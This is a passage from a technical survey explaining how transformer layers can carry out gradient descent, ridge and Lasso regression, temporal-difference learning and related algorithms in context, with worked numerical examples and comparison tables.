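The dot product of the key and query vectors is then aₘ(w·xᵢ) + bₘyᵢ + hₘ, as required. The marker lets the heads give the query token a score so negative that the ReLU sets it to zero. Together the heads add −(η/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(w·xᵢ, yᵢ)xᵢ to every copy of w, up to the approximation error. Unlike the linear attention construction, this one leaves the labels unchanged and stores w in the tokens.

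For the squared error, two heads are enough and the step is exact, because s − y = ReLU(s − y) − ReLU(y − s). In the running example with η = 1 and w = (0, 0), both predictions are below their labels, so only the second head is active. Its weights are 2 and 3 before the division by N, and it adds ½(2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1)) = (2.5, 1.5) to w. In the next layer the predictions are 2.5 and 4, which are too high by 0.5 and 1. Now only the first head is active, and it subtracts (0.75, 0.5) from w, giving (1.75, 1), as in ordinary gradient descent. A final layer with two heads computes w·x_q, so L steps take L + 1 layers.

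Logistic regression with labels 0 and 1 has ℓ′ = g(s) − y, where g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the predicted probability of label 1. No finite sum of ReLUs matches this curve exactly. The general bound that Bai and colleagues use covers every sufficiently smooth ℓ′, and for an error of ε it gives a number of heads of order 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.001 that is a million heads, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. Far fewer are enough for this loss, since joining 36 equally spaced points on g with straight lines keeps the error below 0.001 for all s between −5 and 5 and takes fewer than 40 heads.

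### How the errors add up

Suppose the sum of ReLUs is always within ε of ℓ′ and no input is longer than B_x. One layer's step then differs from the exact gradient step by at most ηεB_x. Later layers could in principle magnify this error, but convexity prevents it. If the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, an exact gradient step never moves two weight vectors further apart. Therefore

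error after ℓ + 1 layers ≤ error after ℓ layers + ηεB_x

and after L layers the error in w is at most LηεB_x. The error in the prediction is at most B_x times that. The theorem also assumes that some minimiser of the loss has length at most B_w/2, where B_w is a fixed bound, and that ε is at most B_w/(2L). These conditions keep w in the region where the approximation holds.

In the running example, the error grows even more slowly than linearly. With η = 1, each step multiplies an error in the slow direction by 0.81 and shrinks errors in the other direction more, so the total never exceeds about five times the error of a single step. On a non-convex loss, the errors can grow exponentially. If each step magnified them by 10%, the first layer's error would be more than 100 times as large after 50 further layers.

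### The theorems for ridge, Lasso and generalised linear models

A generalised linear model predicts the label as g(w·x), where g is a fixed non-decreasing function called the link function. The identity gives linear regression, and the sigmoid gives logistic regression. The loss that matches g has derivative g(w·x) − y with respect to w·x, so each example still changes w along its input in proportion to a residual.

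The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty has a kink at zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't suit it. Bai and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the squared error and then moves every weight towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. Attention computes the gradient step and the MLP does the thresholding. The thresholding is a piecewise linear function of each weight with two kinks, so the theorem allows the MLP 2d hidden units for d weights. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the first gradient step in the running example gives (2.5, 1.5), and the MLP turns this into (0.5, 0), which happens to be the exact Lasso solution for this prompt.

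The table gives the sizes that suffice for a target error ε. Let α and β be lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the unpenalised loss. For squared error, they bound the eigenvalues of XᵀX/N. The condition number κ is (β + λ)/(α + λ) for ridge regression and β/α for generalised linear models. R is the maximum of B_xB_w, the largest label and 1. L_g is the maximum slope of g, C_g measures how smooth g is, and κ_w is L_gB_x²/α + 1.

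| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ridge regression | 2κ log(B_xB_w/2ε) + 1 | 3 | 4R + 8/(β + λ) |
| generalised linear model | 2κ log(L_gB_wB_x/ε) + 1 | order C_g²κ_w²/ε², up to logarithms | order R + C_g/β |
| Lasso | βB_w²/ε + 1 | 2 | order R + (1 + λ)/β |

The norm measures how much a layer's matrices can stretch a vector. For ridge regression and generalised linear models, ε is the prediction error, and for the Lasso it's the amount by which the penalised loss exceeds its minimum.

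In the running example without a penalty, κ is 6.9 and we can take B_xB_w = 10. The ridge theorem then gives a bound of 87 layers for an error of 0.01, plus about 32 for each further decimal place of accuracy. Plain descent with η = 1 needs only 15 steps here, but the theorem covers every prompt within the same limits. The Lasso bound is about 2,600 layers for ε = 0.01. It is much larger because the Lasso theorem assumes no lower limit on the curvature, and without one the guaranteed error of proximal descent falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

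### Near-optimal predictions with logarithmic depth

When labels are noisy, even exact least squares has an expected squared error about dσ²/N above that of the best linear rule, where σ² is the noise variance. Statisticians have shown that this rate is optimal for linear regression. There is little point in computing the solution much more accurately than that. Gradient descent's numerical error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the number needed to reach this accuracy grows only logarithmically with N.

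Corollary 5 of Bai and colleagues uses this idea. If N is at least of order d, up to logarithmic factors, a transformer with O(κ log(κN/σ)) layers has an expected squared error within Õ(dσ²/N) of the best linear rule's, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The labels needn't follow a linear rule, but the depth still grows roughly in proportion to κ.

A similar result holds for the Lasso when the rule has only s nonzero weights. The excess error is then of order σ²s log(d)/N, which is much smaller than dσ²/N when most inputs don't matter. For logistic regression, the excess error has the optimal order d/N with O(log N) layers, but the bound on the number of heads is of order d³N. With 20 coordinates and 40 examples, that bound is 320,000 heads in one layer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

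### Choosing a ridge penalty by validation

A statistician who doesn't know which penalty to use can hold back some of the data, fit several models on the rest, and keep the one that predicts the held-back data best. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that does this in its forward pass. The marker in each token now labels each context example as training or validation. The network fits K predictors to the training examples in parallel, using separate heads for each predictor. Three further layers compute the validation losses and output a weighted average of the predictors whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest.

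The two examples in the running dataset form the training set, and the validation set is one new example, x₃ = (0, 1) with label 1. The candidate penalties are λ = 0.005 and λ = 0.5. (Bai and colleagues average the squared errors, so with two examples these correspond to the earlier penalties of 0.01 and 1.) The second half of the table repeats the calculation after noise raises the second training label from 3 to 5.

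| Training labels | λ | Weights | Prediction for x₃ (label 1) | Validation loss | Prediction for the query (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0.005 | (1.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.99 |
| 2, 3 | 0.5 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 2, 5 | 0.005 | (2.01, 2.96) | 2.96 | 1.92 | 7.93 |
| 2, 5 | 0.5 | (1.8, 1.6) | 1.6 | 0.18 | 5 |

With the same weights, the transformer selects the small penalty when the labels are clean and the large penalty when the noisy label is present. Choosing from a single validation example is unreliable, because noise in its label could reverse the result. The general guarantee therefore includes the largest gap between a predictor's validation loss and its expected loss.

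Bai and colleagues apply this to prompts whose noise level is one of K values. The best possible predictor is a mixture of K ridge regressions, with mixing weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. Their construction uses validation over K penalties rather than trying to reproduce this mixture. It gets within O((log K/N)^{1/3}) of the lowest possible error, with O(log N) layers and O(K) heads. Because of the cube root, halving this bound takes eight times as many examples.

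### Testing the prompt first

The other mechanism tests the data before fitting a model. In the paper's example, the network chooses between linear and logistic regression by applying a function ψ to every label in the prompt and averaging the results. The function is 1 at the labels 0 and 1 and falls linearly to zero within a short distance of each. Its graph therefore has two triangular peaks with three kinks each, so one attention layer with six ReLU heads can compute the average exactly.

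If the average is 1, the network outputs the logistic regression prediction. If the labels come from a continuous distribution, it outputs the least-squares prediction with high probability. The running example has labels 2 and 3, so the network uses least squares. The test depends only on the labels' values, so it would also send a regression prompt to logistic regression if all its labels were 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues call this a toy problem. They also construct a test of whether the inputs and labels are correlated, which would let a network make a prediction only when there is enough signal.

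### What training on many prompts guarantees

Bai and colleagues also ask how many training prompts are enough. Suppose someone finds the transformer with the lowest training loss on n prompts, among all those with L layers, M heads, token width D, MLP width D′ and bounded weights. Its expected loss on a new prompt exceeds the lowest loss achievable at that size by at most a term of order

L √((MD² + DD′)/n)

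up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the labels. The lowest achievable loss can't be higher than that of the constructed transformer, so every construction gives a guarantee for a trained one. For linear regression the excess over the best linear rule is of order κd/√n + dσ²/N. The first term drops below the second once n is about κ²N²/σ⁴. (The paper gives κ²N/σ², which doesn't follow from its own bound.) For logistic regression the first term is √(d⁵N/n), so with 20 coordinates and 40 examples it takes about 10⁸ prompts to bring this term down to 1.

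The guarantee covers the network with the lowest training loss, which gradient-based training may not find, and it concerns only the quality of the predictions.

### What their trained transformers did

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer ReLU-attention transformers on problems with 20 coordinates, starting with a separate network for each of five tasks: linear regression at three noise levels (0, 0.1 and 0.5), sparse regression and linear classification. The networks matched the best standard method on every task except sparse regression. On that task, with three nonzero weights and ten examples, the network did better than least squares and matched the Lasso for some penalties but not for the best one.

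They then trained single networks on mixtures of tasks:

| Training prompts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| four noise levels, from 0.1 to 1 | the best ridge regression at noise 0.1 and at noise 0.5 | approached both |
| regression and classification | least squares and logistic regression | approached both |

Networks trained on only one task did well on that task and worse on the other. The result also held for a GPT-2 model with softmax attention, which made a prediction after every example. After 20 examples, a GPT-2 model trained on two noise levels did better than ridge regression with any single fixed penalty.

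One network adapted its method to the prompt, but the experiments don't show how. Nobody checked whether it used a validation split, and Bai and colleagues leave its internal workings to future work. Vladymyrov and colleagues' linear attention networks adapted to the noise without comparing any candidates. The network that matched least squares had 12 layers, so it can't have been taking one plain gradient step per layer, and neither can the one that Fu and colleagues tested. With 20 coordinates and 40 examples, κ is typically around 34, and 12 such steps at the best fixed learning rate would still leave about half of the slowest component of the error.

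### Softmax attention in place of ReLU attention

ReLU attention and paired tokens bring these constructions some way from standard language models. The pairing is easy to undo. Bai and colleagues show that when x and y arrive in separate tokens, two extra layers with three heads each can copy every input into its label's token. The heads find the right token through the formula

ReLU(c − 1) + ReLU(c + 1) − 2 ReLU(c)

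where c is the difference between the two tokens' example numbers. The result is 1 when c is zero and 0 for every other whole number.

Replacing ReLU attention takes more work. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a softmax head can approximate a ReLU with an upper limit, which returns z = w·x + t when z is between a and b and the nearer limit otherwise. The head works as a lookup table of p evenly spaced values between a and b, called anchors. A linear map before attention creates p tokens, each containing one anchor. An anchor A gets the score 2zA − A², which equals −(z − A)² + z². The z² term is the same for all anchors, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The anchor nearest to z therefore gets the highest score, and if the scores are large enough, the softmax puts nearly all its weight there.

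With anchors at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 and z = 0.73, the head returns about 0.7. The error is at most the anchor spacing, (b − a)/p, plus a term for the softmax weight on other anchors. An accuracy of 0.001 on the range from 0 to 1 therefore requires a thousand anchor tokens, although using several heads reduces the number. Hu and colleagues use this result to show that softmax attention alone can carry out gradient descent in context for ridge regression and generalised linear models. This fills a gap in the theory, but the mechanism is very different from the dense weighted averages of the earlier softmax constructions.

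### An exact softmax step for classification

For one classification loss, softmax attention is exactly the right tool. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* uses labels of +1 and −1 and the exponential loss

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ), where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ

(Its title says logistic regression because theorists often group the two losses together.) Each term of the gradient is −exp(−w·zᵢ)zᵢ. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

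∇L(w)/L(w) = −Σᵢ [exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σₗ exp(−w·zₗ)] zᵢ

The factor in square brackets is a softmax weight, so a single head with keys zᵢ, query vector −w and values αzᵢ adds one step of normalised gradient descent with learning rate α to the token that holds w. This construction has no approximation error and uses one head instead of the large number in Bai and colleagues' bound. The network outputs w rather than a label for a query.

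If the running example's first input has the label +1 and its second has the label −1, then z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (−1, −1). With α = 1 and w = (0, 0), both attention weights are ½ and w becomes (0, −0.5). This classifies x₂ correctly but leaves x₁ on the boundary. Attention puts the most weight on the examples that the current w fits worst, so in the next layer z₁ gets a weight of 0.62 and z₂ gets 0.38. w then becomes (0.24, −0.88), which classifies both inputs correctly.

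Dividing by the loss matters because the gradient of the exponential loss almost vanishes once w fits the examples. The direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest example as far from the boundary as possible. After L layers, the error in direction is of order log(N)/(αL), compared with log log L/log L for ordinary gradient descent. Ignoring constants, with 60 examples and α = 1, the first expression falls to 0.1 after about 40 layers, while the second is still 0.19 after a million.

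The paper also proves a result about training. It trains one layer to reproduce a single step of ordinary gradient descent, using normally distributed inputs with variance σ² per coordinate and a random starting vector of length one. Training begins with all weights at zero. The proof shows that the weight matrices then keep the constructed form throughout, with only two numbers left to learn:

- C₁, the factor on the values, approaches αe^{σ²/2}
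- C₂, the factor on the scores, approaches 1

where α is now the learning rate of the ordinary gradient step. Both limits are accurate to order 1/d, convergence is exponentially fast, and the theorem requires the number of examples to be at least of order d².

Since the trained layer carries out normalised descent, the paper suggests that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the one supervising them. A less surprising explanation is that a softmax head of this form always divides by the sum of the exponentials, so it could only have learned normalised descent. The limit of C₁ fits this explanation. In high dimensions, the loss at a random starting vector is close to e^{σ²/2}, and multiplying by that number cancels the division, so the two methods nearly agree at the starting vectors used in training.

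Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a looped transformer whose error is at most of order log(N)/(αL) + d/N, up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. This bound holds with high probability for a broad class of input distributions, not just the one used in training. In experiments with 500 examples, the looped network stayed very close to normalised gradient descent and consistently did better than ordinary gradient descent. The researchers also trained looped networks of 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch to output the true classifier. The weights of the 20-layer network also took the constructed form, but the researchers have no proof for that case.

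### Training a neural network inside the forward pass

So far the implicit model has been linear in its weights. Bai and colleagues also construct a transformer with 2L layers that takes L approximate gradient steps on a two-layer neural network. The loss is no longer convex, so the bound on the error relative to exact gradient descent grows exponentially with L.

Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, used a language model as the inner model. Their network has fewer than 2 billion weights, and in one forward pass it simulates a transformer with 125 million weights and finetunes it on the input. Earlier constructions needed too much memory for an inner model of this size, and this one saves memory largely through approximations. To test whether the approximate training still works, they used OPT-125M, a small pretrained language model, as the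 inner model. Even with a single training step, the combined network scored 4 to 16 percentage points higher on average than OPT-125M alone.

The outer network is up to 16 times as large as the inner one. Many large language models have far more than 2 billion weights, so one could conceivably contain and train a smaller model. But the gain over OPT-125M shows only that the approximations in a purpose-built network are accurate enough to be useful.

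### Transformers as general-purpose computers

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) studied what a transformer can do if it can run any program. The input sequence contains the program's instructions, a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results. Attention uses position vectors as memory addresses to copy data between the memory and the scratchpad. The transformer runs in a loop and executes one instruction per pass.

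One instruction, called SUBLEQ, is enough for a general-purpose computer. It subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B, stores the result at B, and jumps to instruction C if the result is zero or negative. To add 2 to 3, for example, a program subtracts 2 from a cell holding 0, then subtracts the resulting −2 from 3 to get 5. A looped transformer with nine layers and two heads can run any SUBLEQ program. Giannou and colleagues use a version with 13 layers and one head to run a more flexible instruction with built-in functions, which they apply to approximate matrix inversion and to stochastic gradient descent on neural networks.

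These numbers measure something different from those of Bai and colleagues, although they look better. The depth stays at 13 because the same layers are reused in a loop for as many passes as the program requires. The width can also grow polynomially with the required accuracy. More importantly, the input here includes the algorithm, while an in-context learning prompt contains examples but no instructions for gradient descent, so a trained network would have to store the algorithm in its weights. Giannou and colleagues advise caution because their design has nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

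*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped network of 23 ReLU layers without attention can also act as a programmable computer.

If a looped transformer can run any program, then it can run ridge regression, Newton's method and many algorithms that nobody would expect to find in a language model. We therefore learn almost nothing about a particular algorithm from the fact that some transformer implements it. The size bounds are more informative. Gradient descent for ridge regression can run with three heads per layer and a width proportional to d, which makes it a realistic candidate for a trained network as long as the prompts are well conditioned. A bound of 320,000 heads doesn't make logistic regression a realistic candidate, although the exact softmax step shows that a better construction can greatly reduce such a bound.

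## Temporal-difference learning and other reinforcement learning updates

In every regression and classification prompt so far, each context example came with its correct label, but reinforcement learning usually has no such labels. An agent moves from state to state and receives a numerical reward at each step. It often needs to predict the total reward still to come, which it can't observe from any single step.

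Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions. The value function v gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

A two-state process is enough to show how the algorithms work. State A leads to state B with reward 0, and B ends the process with reward 1. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 1 and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

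One way to estimate values is to wait until the process ends and use the observed total as the label. This is the Monte Carlo method, and it turns the problem back into regression. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton published in 1988, doesn't wait. After each step from s to the next state s′, it computes the TD error

δ = R + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s)

where v̂ is the current estimate. The TD error has the form of a residual, with R + γ v̂(s′) as the label. That label contains an estimate, so it changes as the estimates improve.

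Usually v̂(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of features describing the state. The simplest version, TD(0), adds ηδφ(s) to w after each step. Batch TD(0) averages these changes over all n steps in the prompt.

### One TD update per layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that L layers of linear self-attention can carry out exactly L batch TD(0) updates. Each context token holds one transition, (φ(s), γφ(s′), R). The query token is (φ(s_q), 0, 0), where s_q is the state whose value the network must predict. The weights are

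- P W_V = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1], which keeps only the reward slot
- W_Kᵀ W_Q = [−ηI, ηI, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0]

The attention sum leaves out the query token, and the layer divides the sum by n. The weights are the same as in the least-squares stack, except for the block ηI, which acts on the features of the next state.

The proof is the same induction as for that stack, with TD errors in place of residuals. The claim is that after ℓ layers, the reward slot of transition j holds its TD error under the implicit weights w_ℓ, and the query's slot holds −w_ℓ·φ(s_q). With w₀ = 0, the slots should start at R_j and 0, and they do. The next layer adds to slot j the amount

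(η/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φ(sᵢ)·(γφ(s′ⱼ) − φ(sⱼ)) = (w_{ℓ+1} − w_ℓ)·(γφ(s′ⱼ) − φ(sⱼ))

because (η/n) Σᵢ δᵢφ(sᵢ) is the batch TD update. Slot j then holds the TD error under w_{ℓ+1}. The query has zeros in place of next features, so its slot becomes −w_{ℓ+1}·φ(s_q), and a change of sign at the end gives the predicted value.

The result is exact for every prompt. Wang and colleagues also allow any matrix in place of ηI, which then acts as a preconditioner.

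For the two-state process, let φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1), and let the features after termination be (0, 0). The two context tokens are (1, 0, 0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Setting η = 2 makes the effective step size η/n equal to 1.

| Layers | Reward slot, A to B | Reward slot, B to end | Estimated values of A and B | Query's slot if the query is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
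| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | (0.9, 1) | −0.9 |

The first layer gives B its correct value. This creates an error of 0.9 at A, which the second layer removes. A longer chain with its only reward at the end would need one layer per state, because each layer passes the reward back by one state.

### A learning rule without a loss

The TD error δ depends on w through both v̂(s) and v̂(s′), but TD differentiates only v̂(s). The update therefore only resembles gradient descent on ½δ², and textbooks call TD a semi-gradient method.

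Perhaps TD descends some other loss. The two-state process rules this out. At w = (w_A, w_B), the update is

g(w) = (0.9 w_B − w_A, 1 − w_B)

If g were minus the gradient of a fixed loss, the derivative of its first entry with respect to w_B would equal the derivative of its second entry with respect to w_A, since the order of differentiation makes no difference. The two derivatives are 0.9 and 0, so no such loss exists. (A different loss for each step always exists, as Dherin and colleagues' formula showed, but that is true of any sequence of updates.)

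So an attention layer can implement update rules other than gradient descent. It sums the products of errors and features, and changing one block of its weights turns a rule that descends a loss into one that doesn't. If trained networks do perform gradient descent, the task and the training must help explain why, along with the architecture.

Differentiating both estimates gives a true gradient method, called residual gradient, whose steps are δ(φ(s) − γφ(s′)). On the two-state process with step size 1, its first update also gives (0, 1). The second gives (0.9, 0.19), because the method reduces the error at A partly by lowering the estimate for B, which was already correct. The method diverges at this step size, but converges to (0.9, 1) with any step size below about 0.84.

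When the weights start at zero, the first TD errors equal the rewards, so the first TD update is identical to a least-squares gradient step with the rewards as labels. TD and regression therefore differ only from the second layer on.

Wang and colleagues constructed weights for residual gradient and two other algorithms, again with exact proofs:

| Algorithm | Change to the update | Change to the network |
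|---|---|---|
| residual gradient | multiplies δ by φ(s) − γφ(s′) | second row of W_Kᵀ W_Q becomes [ηI, −ηI, 0] |
| TD(λ) | each error also changes w along the features of earlier states, by less the longer ago they occurred | a different attention mask, containing powers of λ |
| average-reward TD | drops the discount and subtracts the running average reward | two heads, and a spare entry in each token for intermediate results |

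Their mask for TD(λ) multiplies the influence on earlier states by λ at each step, whereas the standard algorithm multiplies it by γλ. Replacing λ with γλ in the mask fixes this. With λ = 1, a single layer then solves the two-state process, since the reward at B immediately raises the estimate for A by 0.9.

### TD weights in trained networks

Wang and colleagues also trained their networks with TD. This outer TD changes the network's weights to improve its value predictions over many random processes. It doesn't require the forward pass to use TD or any other particular algorithm.

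Their main tasks were versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test process, with ten states and random transition probabilities, rewards and features. Each prompt contained 30 transitions. They trained a linear attention layer looped three times, with every entry of both weight matrices trainable. After training on 4,000 processes, the matrices, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the TD construction up to scale. The matrices also matched it when the layer was looped two or four times, and when the task was CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, with randomised physics and rewards.

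Other set-ups gave less clear results:

- With separate weights for each layer, predictions stayed close to those of batch TD, but the block that reads the next state's features faded in the deeper layers.
- Softmax networks also predicted values close to those of batch TD. However, their predictions responded differently to changes in the query's features, unless the true values were linear in the features.
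- If all tasks shared the same features, or the same transition probabilities and starting distribution, the TD weights did not appear.
- A recurrent network got worse as prompts became longer. It had only four hidden units per layer, so this says little about larger ones.

Their theorem about training is much narrower than the experiments. It covers one layer and the average update, and assumes that the features are independent of the process and that their distribution stays the same when coordinates are swapped or change sign. The theorem identifies a set of weights that training never leaves once it enters. In this set, P W_V has a single nonzero entry, and W_Kᵀ W_Q contains only a multiple of the identity for the current state's features and another for the next state's.

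The set includes all-zero weights, which predict nothing, and only the weights whose second multiple is zero carry out a TD step. Wang and colleagues also don't prove that training brings the weights into the set. With one layer starting from zero, TD and least squares coincide, so the theorem doesn't cover what distinguishes TD from least squares.

### Why TD weights might emerge

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) extended the theory to deep looped networks. The prompt lists every state once, with one-hot features and its reward. In place of an observed next state, it gives the average features of the next state, which are the transition probabilities because the features are one-hot. With step size 1, each pass through the layer multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For γ = 0.9, the error after the 30 passes used in the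 experiments is at most about 4% of the largest state value.

The size of the average update to the network's weights is zero when training has, on average, nothing left to change. At the TD weights, it tends to zero as the number of passes L grows, because the expected TD error of the network's output shrinks like γᴸ while the output's gradient grows at most like L². Since the size of the update can't be negative, the TD weights are a global minimum of it in this limit. The same holds if Monte Carlo returns replace the TD targets in training.

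The TD weights need not be the only global minimum. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on the converged output alone can't identify the TD rule, because TD with any step size between 0 and 1 has the same fixed point. In the two-state process, a step size of ½ gives (0, 0.5) after one layer but still converges to (0.9, 1). Supervising the outputs of the first two layers identifies the rule if the training tasks are varied enough.

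Wang, Chandra and Zhang's experiments are stronger evidence than the minimum itself. They trained looped networks on 20,000 random chains, in 20 runs with TD and 20 with Monte Carlo returns. On average, both kinds of training produced the TD weights, with a little noise. The Monte Carlo result is more interesting because the forward pass came to use TD even though the training didn't. The token layout made this easier, since it already places γφ(s′) next to φ(s).

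Two papers from May 2026 relax other assumptions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a softmax layer that performs a weighted version of the TD update. The layer's estimates converge if each update brings them closer together, and its weights are again a global minimum of a training loss. The theory doesn't yet cover sampled trajectories or choosing actions. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces depth with generated tokens, so the same layer performs another batch TD update at each generation step. With most weights fixed at zero, its training objective leads to the batch TD solution for each trajectory. The remaining error comes from the limited data and vanishes as the trajectory grows.

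### Bandits and planning

An agent also has to choose actions. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, constructed transformers that approximate three algorithms for doing so:

- **LinUCB** is for linear bandits, where the agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. It predicts rewards by ridge regression and adds a bonus for actions whose reward is uncertain.
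- **Thompson sampling** draws a random w from the distribution of weights that are plausible given the data, then picks the action that is best for that w.
- **UCB-VI** is for processes with several states. It estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plans by computing values backwards from the last step.

LinUCB shows how these algorithms build on regression. For an action with feature vector a, its score is

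w·a + α √(aᵀ M⁻¹ a), where M = λI + Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ

Here w is the ridge solution and α sets the size of the bonus. If the inputs of the running regression example are past actions and the labels are their rewards, the ridge weights with λ = 1 are again (1.4, 0.8). With α = 1, the action (1, 0) has a predicted reward of 1.4 and a bonus of 0.63, while (0, 1.5) has a predicted reward of 1.2 and a bonus of 1.16. LinUCB picks (0, 1.5), despite its lower predicted reward, because the past data leave its reward more uncertain.

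A network can approximate the ridge solution with the methods of earlier sections, but it must also approximate the square root and the choice of the highest score. Lin and colleagues use a soft version of UCB-VI that gives every action a probability instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

They also analyse supervised pretraining, in which a network learns to imitate the actions of an existing algorithm, and prove that the trained network behaves like that algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang find this unsurprising, since imitation was the training objective. They also call the constructed weights overly complicated and see no evidence that training could produce them. The second objection matters less for the imitation result, because there the construction only has to show how well a network of a given size can do, as in Bai and colleagues' guarantee.

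### Scored outputs as an implicit policy gradient

Language models can improve an answer if the prompt contains earlier attempts with their scores. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compares this with REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward first.

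In their construction, token i holds an output embedding yᵢ and its score rᵢ. The key contains only the score, the value contains only the embedding, and the query token has a 1 in place of a score. Linear attention then changes the query token's hidden state h to

h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

For REINFORCE, suppose the model chooses output y with probability proportional to exp(h·W_out y), where W_out is the output matrix. The gradient of the log-probability of yᵢ with respect to h is W_out(yᵢ − ȳ), where ȳ is the model's average output embedding. If we subtract the mean from the scores, they sum to zero and the ȳ terms cancel. If W_out is also the identity, the REINFORCE step on h equals the attention update.

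The equality is exact under these conditions, but Kaneko and Baldwin call the general case a structural analogy. Centring the scores changes the update. Suppose there are three possible outputs with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the prompt shows the first two with scores 1 and 3. With centred scores and η = 1, attention changes h by (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which makes the worse output less likely. With raw scores it changes h by (0.5, 1.5, 0), so the worse output becomes more likely relative to the one that isn't in the prompt. Softmax attention has a similar problem, because its weights are always positive.

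They then tested five open-weight language models with eight scored outputs per prompt, using raw scores. Outputs with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74 depending on the model and task. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlations to about zero. The changes were also similar in direction to those from one step of REINFORCE finetuning, with cosine similarities above 0.45.

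In another test, they looked for attention heads whose key-query dot products tracked the scores. Halving the output of these heads weakened the correlation between score and probability change by 31 to 42%, while doing the same to random heads weakened it by at most 4%.

These experiments show that the models use the scores and that certain heads play a causal role, but they are much weaker evidence that the models compute a policy gradient. The prompts listed the outputs in ascending order of score and asked for a new output with a higher score. A model that follows this instruction will favour high-scoring outputs whatever algorithm it uses. The probability changes also shrank roughly like 1/N as the number of examples grew, which fits the construction but also fits almost any method that averages over the examples.

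## What the constructions assume and what they cost

The table compares the main constructions for inputs with d coordinates and scalar labels. "Joined" means x and y share a token, and the width is the number of entries per token. A construction counts as exact if its layers produce the same numbers as the algorithm's step, apart from rounding.

| Algorithm | Construction | Attention | Tokens | Layers per step | Width | Result |
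|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, least squares | von Oswald and colleagues | linear | joined | 1 | d + 1 | exact |
| the same | von Oswald and colleagues | softmax, two heads | joined | 1 | d + 1 | approximate |
| preconditioned gradient descent | Ahn and colleagues | linear | joined | 1 | d + 1 | exact |
| functional gradient descent | Cheng and colleagues | any kernel | joined | 1 | d + 1 | exact |
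| stochastic gradient descent | Akyürek and colleagues | softmax, with MLPs | separate | 9 per example | order d | approximate |
| ridge regression by Sherman–Morrison | Akyürek and colleagues | softmax, with MLPs | separate | more than 12 per example | order d² | approximate |
| Newton's iteration for an inverse | Giannou, Yang and colleagues | linear | data and three identity matrices | 1, plus 3 in total | 4d + 3 | exact |
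| gradient descent, ridge regression | Bai and colleagues | ReLU | joined, with a copy of w | 1 | order d | exact |
| gradient descent, other convex losses | Bai and colleagues | ReLU, often many heads | joined, with a copy of w | 1 | order d | approximate |
| normalised gradient descent, exponential loss | *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* | softmax | yᵢxᵢ, and one token for w | 1 | 2d | exact |
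| batch TD(0) | Wang, Blaser and colleagues | linear | one transition each | 1 | 2d + 1 | exact |

Most of these constructions work the same way. The dot product of a key and a query vector measures how similar two inputs are, the value contains an error, and the skip connection adds the weighted errors to a running prediction. Using a different similarity function gives functional gradient descent, and using TD errors instead of residuals gives TD learning.

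Some rows depart from this pattern. If the tokens store w, the skip connection accumulates w instead of a prediction. In Newton's iteration, the values hold pieces of a matrix rather than errors. Akyürek and colleagues use attention only to copy, and do the multiplication in the MLPs.

The constructions also differ a lot in depth and width. With 20 coordinates, 40 examples and a condition number of 34, plain gradient descent needs 79 layers of width 21 to reduce the slowest component of the error to 1%, even at the best fixed learning rate. Newton's iteration with the best starting scale needs 12 steps, which take 15 layers of width 83. The Sherman–Morrison construction takes roughly 500 layers of width 1,303.

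### Joining x and y

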